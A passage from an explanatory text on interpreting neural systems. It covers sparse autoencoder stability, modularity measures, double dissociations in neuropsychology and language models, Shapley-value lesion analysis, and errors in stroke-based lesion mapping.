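If neurons are the wrong units, researchers can look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity *h* from a list of directions *d*ᵢ, using only a few at a time:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times \text{penalty for active units}$$

Here *b* is a constant and *z*ᵢ ≥ 0 is the activity of the *i*-th new unit. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of units to be active. In the example above, an autoencoder with three units could learn the directions for rugby, chess and chemistry, because each text about a single subject would then need only one unit. Researchers usually call the new units features, hoping that they correspond to the features the network uses.

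The researcher chooses how many units an autoencoder has, and that number changes what the units represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example of three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six units can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with nine units can have one for every combination, so it needs only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine units, even if the network itself stores colour and shape separately.

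Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders for GPT-2 Small that ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 units. They moved units from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some units improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 units had a unit for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other units made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

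Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a large one had learned. It broke down a unit for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, but the result still casts doubt on whether the large autoencoder's units are basic. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

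The effect of removing a unit depends on the choice of autoencoder. Removing "blue" from the six-unit autoencoder affects every blue object, while removing "blue square" from the nine-unit one affects only blue squares. The same network could therefore seem to have a shared component in one analysis and a dedicated one in the other.

Chance also affects which units an autoencoder finds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on the same activity from GPT-2 in the same order, changing only the random numbers they started from. They counted two units as a match if their directions were within about 46° of each other, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times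 as much training, around 8% were still unstable.

The stable units matter more than the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable units as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones being active less often, but this still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than deleting the stable units did. Unstable units also tended to respond to superficial features such as word fragments. In a version of GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most of the stability disappeared, although an automatic method could still produce convincing descriptions of the units.

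Another type of autoencoder had almost no unstable units, but its reconstruction accounted for 83% of the variation in the activity instead of 89%. The researchers could therefore have made their units look much more reproducible by accepting a worse fit.

Individual unstable units rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the space in every run. Two runs can therefore describe the same region with different sets of units, and neither set is the correct one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features shared a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the units they learned for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, though, the shared region has an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the whole space, so some of the agreement between runs may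 simply reflect its size. The researchers also don't claim that every unstable unit arises in this way.

A unit that reappears in all 96 runs could still split into several in a larger autoencoder, because every run had the same number of units. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as another hypothesis to test. For the unstable units, one option is to remove the whole region they share, which doesn't depend on how a particular run divided it. But that region probably holds many features, and removing it would affect all of them at once.

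## Modules and the use of double dissociations to find them

When several tasks share a component, removing it can disturb all of them. Removals are easier to interpret in a system made of modules. A module is a group of components that interact much more with one another than with the rest of the system, and that researchers can change or remove without disturbing the rest.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, described such systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and called them nearly decomposable. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures soon even out within each room but take much longer to even out between rooms. In the short run each room behaves almost as if the others weren't there,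 and in the long run it is affected only by their average temperatures.

A small calculation shows why removals are informative in a system like this. Take four units, each of which settles at an activity of 1 plus a weighted sum of the others' activity:

$$x_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,x_j$$

The units form two pairs, with weights of 0.5 within a pair and 0.01 between pairs, so each unit settles at about 2.08. If we hold one unit at zero, its partner's activity falls by 50%, but the other pair's falls by only 3%. If we instead spread the same total weight evenly, every connection has a weight of about 0.173 and there are no pairs. Each unit still settles at about 2.08, but removing any one of them lowers the other three by 27%. Someone who knew nothing about the weights could therefore find the pairs in the first system by removing units one at a time.

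### Three meanings of "modular"

The usual measure of modular wiring is Mark Newman's *Q*. It compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share you would expect if the connections were shuffled at random and each component kept its number of connections:

$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - P_{ij}\right)\delta_{g_i g_j}$$

*M* is the number of connections, *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if components *i* and *j* are connected and 0 otherwise, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that they are connected after shuffling. The last term is 1 if the two components are in the same group and 0 otherwise. If 90% of connections fall inside two equal groups, and 50% would after shuffling, *Q* is 0.4. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5.

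Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, call this structural modularity and distinguish it from functional modularity, which is the degree to which modules do separate jobs. One sign of functional modularity is that damage to one module leaves the others working. A system can have structural modularity without functional modularity. For example, if a single cable joins a generator to the lights of a house, the wiring is highly modular, but the lights still go out without the generator. *Q* does not reflect this dependence because it is calculated from the number of connections, not from what they carry.

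The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "module" in a third way in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are mental processes, such as those that analyse what we see, and most importantly, they can use only a limited part of what the person knows. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) lists Fodor's other criteria, which include being innate, hard-wired and specific to one domain. None of these requires a module's neurons to be close together. A process could be cut off from the rest of a person's knowledge even if its neurons were scattered across the brain, and a surgeon could not then remove it cleanly.

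Other psychologists use "module" for components with none of Fodor's properties. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, suggests that avoiding the word altogether might be less confusing.

### The logic of double dissociation

Neuropsychologists look for the mind's components by studying people with brain damage. They particularly value a double dissociation, a pair of results in which one removal impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while another does the reverse. In practice, the "spared" task is often just less impaired. For example, Bullinaria describes two patients who both had trouble reading after brain damage. The table gives the percentage of words each read correctly.

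| Patient | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55 | 36 |
| PW | 13 | 67 |

We could infer little from PW's scores alone, because abstract words might simply be harder, so any damage to a single reading system would affect them first. CAV's scores are evidence against that explanation. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, made the same argument about touch and vision. If damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual but not tactile discrimination, vision may be more vulnerable to damage there. He therefore wanted a second group of patients with damage elsewhere and the opposite deficit.

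Two patients can each do better on a different task even when both tasks depend on one system, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the tasks use separate modules. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource, which brain damage reduces. Scores on task 1 stay perfect until more than half the resource is gone and then drop to zero, while scores on task 2 decline steadily. A patient with 60% of the resource left scores 100 on task 1 and 60 on task 2. A patient with 30% left scores 0 on task 1 and 30 on task 2. The second patient does better on task 2 than on task 1, but scores lower than the first patient on both.

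The comparison has to be between patients on the same task. Let *f* and *g* be the scores on the two tasks, neither of which ever improves when the resource *r* shrinks. If patient A beats patient B on task 1, then

$$f(r_A) > f(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_A) \geq g(r_B)$$

so B cannot beat A on task 2. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the same proof for any two measures that depend on a single process in this way. CAV and PW pass the test, since CAV was better on abstract words and PW was better on concrete ones. Their scores therefore rule out a single resource, but they don't tell us what the alternative is.

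Inferring separate modules requires further assumptions, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) lists three. The first is that the mind consists of partly independent components. The second is that damage can remove components but cannot add new ones, so that what remains works as it did before, as far as it can. The third is that all healthy people have the same components, which allows researchers to combine findings from two different patients. The lobster circuits described earlier give reason for caution about the third assumption, since circuits that behave alike can depend on different synapses.

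One of the method's successes came in the study of memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fit the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Elizabeth Warrington then found that another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words normally. Her colleague Tim Shallice told her this was theoretically impossible. The finding shifted opinion towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

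KF's deficit provided most of the evidence here, because the theory had already accounted for HM's. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater argues that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it.

### Opposite deficits from one network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed that a network without separate modules for abstract and concrete words can produce the pattern seen in the patients CAV and PW. Separate modules are the obvious explanation for that pattern, but the brain may not have them.

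As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned to read 40 words. It mapped letters to meanings through a layer of 10 hidden units, and meanings to sounds through another. A set of "clean-up" units helped turn a roughly correct meaning into the exact one. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words.

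Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words, with their richer meanings, relied more on the clean-up units, and abstract words relied more on the direct route. Random damage to either set could also produce either deficit. This matters because neuropsychologists often argue from single patients, and the most famous patients are those with the most striking deficits.

Bullinaria doesn't think this refutes the usual inference. The two sets of connections do different things, and he thinks the dispute is about whether to call them modules. He is right that the double dissociation pointed to a real difference within the network. But the difference was between a direct route and a mechanism for correcting errors, so it would have been wrong to label the two sites "abstract words" and "concrete words".

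He also argues that many of the double dissociations in early network models were artifacts of the networks' small size. In a small network, one hidden unit can contribute so much to an output that it acts as a module. He measured this by dividing each unit's contribution to an output by the sum of all contributions. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the sum, because contributions of opposite sign cancelled out. With 100 hidden units, very few were. In work with Chater, he found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones. Plaut's hidden layers were very small by this standard, and chance may have affected his results, especially those from random damage.

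But Bullinaria found an exception. Frequent items also survive damage well, so a common irregular item can compete with a rare regular one. He reports that damage that is spread across a large network with no modules can produce a strong double dissociation between these two kinds of item. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that psychologists have used a double dissociation between regular and irregular past tenses to argue for separate brain mechanisms for rules and words. Irregular English verbs tend to be common, so that argument needs to account for frequency.

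Connections between regions can also make double dissociations misleading. In *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Brain Lesions* (2000), Malcolm Young, Claus Hilgetag and Jack Scannell simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. A lesion reduced activity in other regions as well as the damaged one. Every conventional way of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong places.

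The electronic till from the previous section shows how this can happen even without interactions as complex as the brain's. Removing the price list stops the till from totalling bills but not from counting customers, and removing the door sensor does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, and it correctly shows that each task needs something the other doesn't. But the adder, which both tasks use, adds up the bills, not the price list. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that, strictly speaking, researchers must test every combination of intact and damaged regions to work out what each region contributes.

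### The neuropsychologists' defence

Davies replies that these counterexamples refute a claim hardly anyone makes, that modules can be deduced from double dissociations. On his account, neuropsychologists ask which theory best explains all the evidence, as other scientists do. He notes that there are papers titled "What do double dissociations prove?" and "Why double dissociations don't mean much", but none titled "Reaction times don't mean much", although no theory follows logically from reaction times either.

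This is a good reply to anyone who rejects double dissociations because other explanations are possible. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out as early as 1968 that the inference isn't logically valid, although Teuber once called double dissociations "conclusive proof". Davies also separates two conclusions that critics often confuse. Teuber wanted to know where functions are located, so his definition required damage in two different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists usually drop that requirement because they want to know what components the mind has, wherever they are. Assigning a function to the wrong part of the brain is a much more serious mistake for Teuber's project than for theirs.

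But this defence makes the inference depend on the quality of the rival theories, and for a long time these were mostly diagrams of boxes and arrows. Davies cites Mark Seidenberg's complaint that such diagrams weren't specific enough to derive detailed predictions from. With theories this unspecific, a separate box for each task will often look like the best explanation only because nobody has worked out how a single system would behave when damaged. Plaut's network was useful because it provided a detailed rival theory.

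Another danger is that no result could count against modules. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein observed that lesions rarely abolish one ability and leave all the others intact. Ramminger and colleagues point out that a supporter of modules can always dismiss a case as not pure enough. Independent evidence about the anatomy makes that reply harder to defend. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* combined observations of healthy people with those of a patient, JB, whose short-term memory for speech sounds was selectively impaired. It concludes that, at least for this kind of memory, the separate mental components are also separate in the brain, and leaves open whether the same is true of word meaning or planning.

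### Modular wiring without specialised modules

A researcher who knows that a brain's wiring is modular might expect the modules to have separate functions. Béna and Goodman tested this in networks with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. Which digit the network had to name depended on whether the two were both odd, both even or one of each. A module could therefore specialise in its own digit and need only one bit of information about the other, whether it was odd or even.

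All possible connections within each module were present, and the researchers varied the proportion *p* of possible connections between the modules. For this design

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

After training, they measured how closely each module was linked to each digit, in three ways. They trained a probe to read the digits from one module. They trained a readout on both modules together and then silenced one. And they checked how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. They rescaled each score so that 0 meant no link and 1 a perfect one. If *s*ₘ(*k*) is the score of module *m* for digit *k*, specialisation is

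$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big|\big[s_1(1) - s_1(2)\big] - \big[s_2(1) - s_2(2)\big]\Big|$$

Two modules that each score 0.9 for their own digit and 0.7 for the other's have a specialisation of only 0.2.

Even when *Q* was above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum of 0.5. This makes sense because at a *Q* of 0.4 about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remain, and the task needs only one bit to cross between modules. With a single connection each way, *Q* is 0.498. The top fifth of *Q*'s range therefore covers everything from about 69 connections each way to just one, so a connectome with a high *Q* may still have plenty of capacity for mixing information.

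Limited resources encouraged specialisation. The number of connections between modules mattered most when each module saw only its own digit. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when each became too small to recognise two digits alone. Specialisation also required the two digits to vary independently, because if they usually matched, knowing one revealed much about the other.

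Specialisation also changed within a single run. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so the same two modules could appear specialised when measured early in the run and general-purpose when measured later.

These networks are small and do one artificial task, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that *Q* may not be the best measure of structure. Their three measures of function are also limited because they only assess what information a module holds. Even the silencing test used a newly trained readout instead of the network's own answers. A module could hold information about the other digit that the network doesn't use, in which case the modules would be more separate in their effects than the scores suggest.

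### Modules in language models

In the August preprint *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report much clearer specialisation in systems that nobody designed to have it. They tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks fell into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

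Each problem came in two versions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers gave every neuron in the feed-forward blocks a score:

$$\text{attribution} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Here *z* is the neuron's activity, and *L* is the logit difference between the two answers. A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the versions and the answer is sensitive to that difference. The score estimates the effect of activation patching without a separate run for every neuron. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

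They then patched the neurons selected for one task during a different task, replacing their activity with what it would have been on the other version of the second problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they came from different domains. (The paper's breakdown by model gives slightly different averages, 23.5 and 2.7.) The table shows the average loss for each domain in percentage points.

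| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The language results show an unusually clean double dissociation, repeated across many tasks. The differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant. GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, showed a division between language and everything else but no finer divisions, so the method doesn't automatically produce this result. Similarity in the wording of the tasks explained only part of the pattern.

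However, the method is poorly suited to finding shared components. If a neuron does the same thing on both versions of a problem, the first term in its score is zero, however much the model depends on it. Patching it would also change nothing, because the old and new activity are the same. Neither stage can therefore detect a component that every task needs in the same way, like the till's power supply. Han and colleagues also scored the neurons only at the last position before the answer, and they didn't test attention heads. Most of the evidence for sharing in language models comes from attention heads, such as those that GPT-2 Medium uses for both indirect objects and colours. A model could easily have shared heads that move information and more specialised neurons that process it.

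The size of the losses also depends on the intervention. Patching in activity from the other version pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, replacing the neurons' activity with its average, instead of patching, reduced the loss within a domain from 19.6 points to 6.2 for language and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Losses were still larger within domains than between them, but the neurons look much less necessary with this intervention.

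The boundary between domains also blurs as the sets grow. With the top 5% of neurons in that model, patching reduced performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. Even for the smallest sets, the reported overlap means that tasks from different domains shared about 6% of their selected neurons, compared with 0.1% for randomly chosen sets. Tasks in the same domain shared only about 23%, so a domain looks more like a group of loosely related circuits than a single module. Some of the sharing within physical reasoning may also reflect the format of the questions, since seven of its nine tasks used the same two-example template.

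Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed it separately. They compare this to wings, which evolved independently in bats and birds. But language models learn from human-written text, so they may pick up divisions that come from human minds or from the way people write about different subjects. The comparison would be stronger if the models had learned without human data.

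### Where modules come from

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed one way modules can arise without a designer. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), they used a computer to evolve four-input circuits of logic gates. One goal was to check whether the first two inputs differed *and* the last two differed. The other was to check whether the first two differed *or* the last two did. With a fixed goal, the circuits usually evolved into non-modular designs. When the goal switched every 20 generations, they evolved a module for each comparison and needed only small changes to adapt to each switch. This works only if the goals share parts, because switching between unrelated goals doesn't favor keeping the same modules.

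In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that modules can evolve without a changing goal if selection favours networks with few connections. They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina and combine the results. Networks selected for both performance and few connections were much more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and also performed better. A real nervous system has to build, maintain and make room for every connection, so the pressure to have few connections is always present. Béna and Goodman note that two later studies that penalised connections during training needed additional techniques before modules appeared, so a penalty alone may not always be enough.

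Han and colleagues argue that their models faced no such pressure, because nothing in training penalised using many neurons. They suggest instead that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering during both training and use. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Developers also often penalise large weights during training, which is a mild form of connection cost.

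In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron could interact directly with only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of several simple Python tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they held everything else at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. When the researchers deleted the circuit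 and left the rest of the model intact, the model could no longer do the task.

A small circuit isn't necessarily a module. Two circuits of a dozen components each could share half their components, and removing one circuit would then damage the other. But small circuits are practical to check for overlap component by component.

At a given model size, forcing more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability.

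## Why removing one component at a time misjudges interacting components

Components within a module interact strongly, and in most systems some components also interact across module boundaries. The effect of removing one component therefore depends on which others are working, so researchers who remove components one at a time can misjudge what each one does.

An emergency lamp that can run on either mains power or a battery stays lit when only one of them is disconnected. It goes dark when both are disconnected, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

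To put this generally, let *N* be the full set of *n* components, and let *v*(*S*) be the system's performance when only the components in *S* are working. The effect of removing component *i* alone is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus i)$$

This compares just two of the system's 2ⁿ possible states.

### Sharing out the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to use all of those states in 1953, for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Start with nothing working and add the components one by one. Each gets credit for the change in performance when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all *n*! possible orders:

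$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here *S*ᵢ(*R*) is the set of components that come before *i* in the order *R*. For the lamp, A is the mains supply, B is the battery and C is the bulb. The score is 100 if the lamp is lit and 0 if it isn't.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
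| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

Removing one component at a time gives a value of 0 for each of the two supplies and 100 for the third component. The supplies' Shapley values are positive, and the Shapley values of all the components always add up to the intact system's score minus its score with everything removed.

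A separate formula measures how far two components depend on each other:

$$I_{ij} = v(N) - v(N \setminus i) - v(N \setminus j) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\})$$

This interaction is zero if removing both components does as much damage as the two separate removals added together, negative if it does more, and positive if it does less. For the two power supplies, it is 100 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −100.

The interaction between the mains supply and the bulb is 100 − 100 − 0 + 0, or zero, although mains power can't light the lamp without a bulb. The battery hides this dependence. If you repeat the test without the battery, the interaction becomes +100. So an interaction of zero doesn't show that two components don't depend on each other.

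### A blocker and the part that cancels it

Many cars have an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting unless a chip in the key sends the right code. If you remove the chip, the car won't start. If you then remove the immobiliser as well, the car starts again. Someone who tried only single removals would conclude that the engine needs the chip in the same way it needs the fuel pump.

Suppose the rest of the car always works, and the score is 100 if the car starts and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction between D and E is then 100 − 100 − 0 + 100 = +100. But two components that need each other, such as a lock and its only key, also have an interaction of 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +100. The table compares these two arrangements with two others.

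| Arrangement of two components | Effect of removing each | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does half the work | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 100, 100 | 50, 50 | +100 |
| Either is enough | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | −100 |
| D blocks, E cancels D | 0, 100 | −50, 50 | +100 |

Shapley values don't distinguish the top three rows, and the interaction doesn't distinguish "both are needed" from "D blocks, E cancels D". With two components, researchers can tell the arrangements apart by looking at all four scores. With 50 components, there are too many scores to inspect, so researchers rely on summaries, each of which loses some information.

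### The neuron that seemed not to matter

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single removals with Shapley values in a network that plays Space Invaders, one of the games that Jonas and Kording ran on their chip. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had chosen both the connections and their weights. Twelve input neurons received a compressed description of two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. Six output neurons each represented one action.

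The network was a weak player, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for people. It scored 175 when its input was random noise and 129 when its weights were shuffled, so it did use its input.

Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a neuron by cutting all its connections, then had the network play 8,192 games. Removing either of two input neurons, −1 and −9, did serious damage. Most of the others made little difference when removed, including neuron 0, which had 11 connections. When they then cut connections one at a time, the most damaging cut was neuron 0's connection to itself, one of the 11 they had already cut together with little effect.

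The Shapley analysis gave a different ranking, with neuron 0 first among the neurons and its self-connection first among the connections. A connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had changed nothing.

The car example explains most of this. Neuron 0 represented doing nothing. Input −4 excited it, and its inhibitory self-connection limited its activity so that the player could choose other actions. When the self-connection was removed, neuron 0 became overactive and the player stopped acting. When the connection from −4 was removed as well, nothing excited neuron 0 and the player recovered. The connection from −4 corresponds to the immobiliser and the self-connection to the chip, and removing the whole neuron removed both.

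The relationship between two inputs made the problem worse. Input −1 drove neuron 4, which produced one of the network's most frequent actions, and tended to fall when input −4 rose. With the self-connection removed, neuron 4 therefore received less input just as neuron 0 received more.

Evolution could have deleted the connection from −4, but instead it added another connection that cancelled it. Removing this added connection then harmed the network more than removing any other. Every weight stayed fixed throughout, so none of this required compensation over time.

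The comparison with the car doesn't explain neuron 0's rank. Removing the neuron always removes both the blocker and its canceller, which should leave the neuron's Shapley value near zero. It must rank first because of combinations in which other neurons are missing too. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute its rank to the self-connection, but their account explains the ranking of the connections better than that of the neuron.

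They also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Removals that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, which could have given false confidence in the single-removal ranking. This pattern isn't independent support for the ranking, because both measurements came from the same removals, and the changes in correlation had no relation to the Shapley values.

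Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-removal results biased, which seems too strong because single removals and Shapley values measure different things. The single removal shows that an engineer who wants a smaller network can delete neuron 0. A Shapley value averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components can join, and on average half of the others are still missing when it does. Removing a neuron from the intact network measures its contribution when it joins last, which happens in one out of 19 orders. The advantage of the Shapley value is that it can draw attention to components that single removals miss.

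Fakhar and Hilgetag agree that the analysis doesn't show what a component computes. They found the blocker and its canceller by looking at the connections and activity of the neurons it had picked out. The number for neuron 0 would have been the same if the neuron had stood for firing or moving left, provided the scores were the same.

### Second lesions that restore behaviour

In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats with damage to the visual cortex on one side recovered some of their lost vision after a second lesion, to the superior colliculus on the other side. This is known as the Sprague effect. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head. Zavaglia and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers reversed one-sided neglect in cats, a failure to respond to things on one side, by inactivating cortical or collicular regions on both sides.

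One explanation is that the two sides compete by inhibiting each other. Damage to one side leaves the other too strong, and a second lesion restores the balance. The Space Invaders network shows that such competition is enough to produce the effect, but not that it explains the effect in cats. Brains can also change between operations, and the mechanism is still partly unknown.

Geneticists have tested pairs of removals on a much larger scale. Costanzo and colleagues made more than 23 million yeast strains, each with mutations in two genes, for *A Global Genetic Interaction Network Maps a Wiring Diagram of Cellular Function* (2016). About 550,000 of the strains grew worse than expected from the single mutants, and about 350,000 grew better. Together these are roughly 4% of the strains, so most pairs of genes showed no detectable interaction in their effect on growth.

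Whether two mutations count as interacting depends on the combined effect you would expect if they didn't interact. The formula above adds the losses, whereas yeast geneticists usually multiply the growth rates. Suppose one mutant grows at 80% of the normal rate, another at 50%, and the double mutant at 35%. Adding the losses predicts 30%, so the double mutant grows faster than expected and the interaction is positive. Multiplying the rates predicts 40%, so it grows more slowly than expected and the interaction is negative. Neither rule is wrong, but anyone who claims that two genes interact needs to state which one they used.

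Costanzo and colleagues found that negative interactions tended to link genes with related functions, while positive interactions often reflected general regulatory connections. This is consistent with the table above, where a positive score is ambiguous.

### Strokes damage several regions at once

Researchers can't choose which regions of a person's brain to remove, so they rely mostly on strokes, which damage whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. The usual method divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and tests whether patients with damage in each voxel are more likely to have a particular deficit.

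Suppose a function depends on all of region A and not at all on region B. Five patients have strokes that damage the front of A, five others have strokes that damage the back of A, and all ten strokes also damage B because the same artery supplies both regions. Ten other patients have damage elsewhere. B is damaged in every patient with the deficit and in no one else, while each half of A is damaged in only half of the patients with the deficit. Testing each voxel separately therefore makes B look more important than A.

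Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large such errors could be. They took brain scans from 581 stroke patients and simulated a deficit that depended on a single voxel, so they knew the right answer. They then ran the usual analysis and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the region the analysis identified. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe.

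The errors tended to follow the arteries, so a larger study would not average them out. When Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to either of two areas linked to neglect, the analysis located the deficit in the superior temporal gyrus, which is in neither area. An earlier study of real patients had placed neglect in the same gyrus. That study may still be right, but we would expect the same result if the other two areas were responsible.

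Mah and colleagues then trained a classifier on all the voxels together, and it correctly identified both areas. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) extended the test in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, using the same 581 patients and 41 brain areas. They compared two methods that analyse each area separately with two that analyse all areas together, one based on machine learning and one on Shapley values. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of areas that a method correctly classed as relevant or irrelevant.

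| Simulated function | Correlation, area by area | Group comparison, area by area | Machine learning | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Both of two areas needed, all-or-nothing | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two areas enough, all-or-nothing | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Product of two areas' intactness | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Average of two areas' intactness | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

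The methods that analyze all areas together did better every time, but their results were much less impressive when the deficit depended on the amount of damage. A method that identified no areas would score 95%, because only two of the 41 areas were relevant. Most of the mistakes in the last two rows were small, though. The two better methods assigned 8% to 19% of the total importance to wrongly identified areas, compared with 87% to 89% for the others.

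Zavaglia, Malherbe and their co-workers describe the function in the last row as redundant, but by the interaction formula it has no interaction, because each area contributes half. They also trained the two better methods in more than one way and reported whichever version was most accurate. Nobody could make that choice with real patients, because the right answer is unknown. They cite another comparison of 13 methods that found no clear advantage for considering all areas together.

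### Many links between damage and deficits

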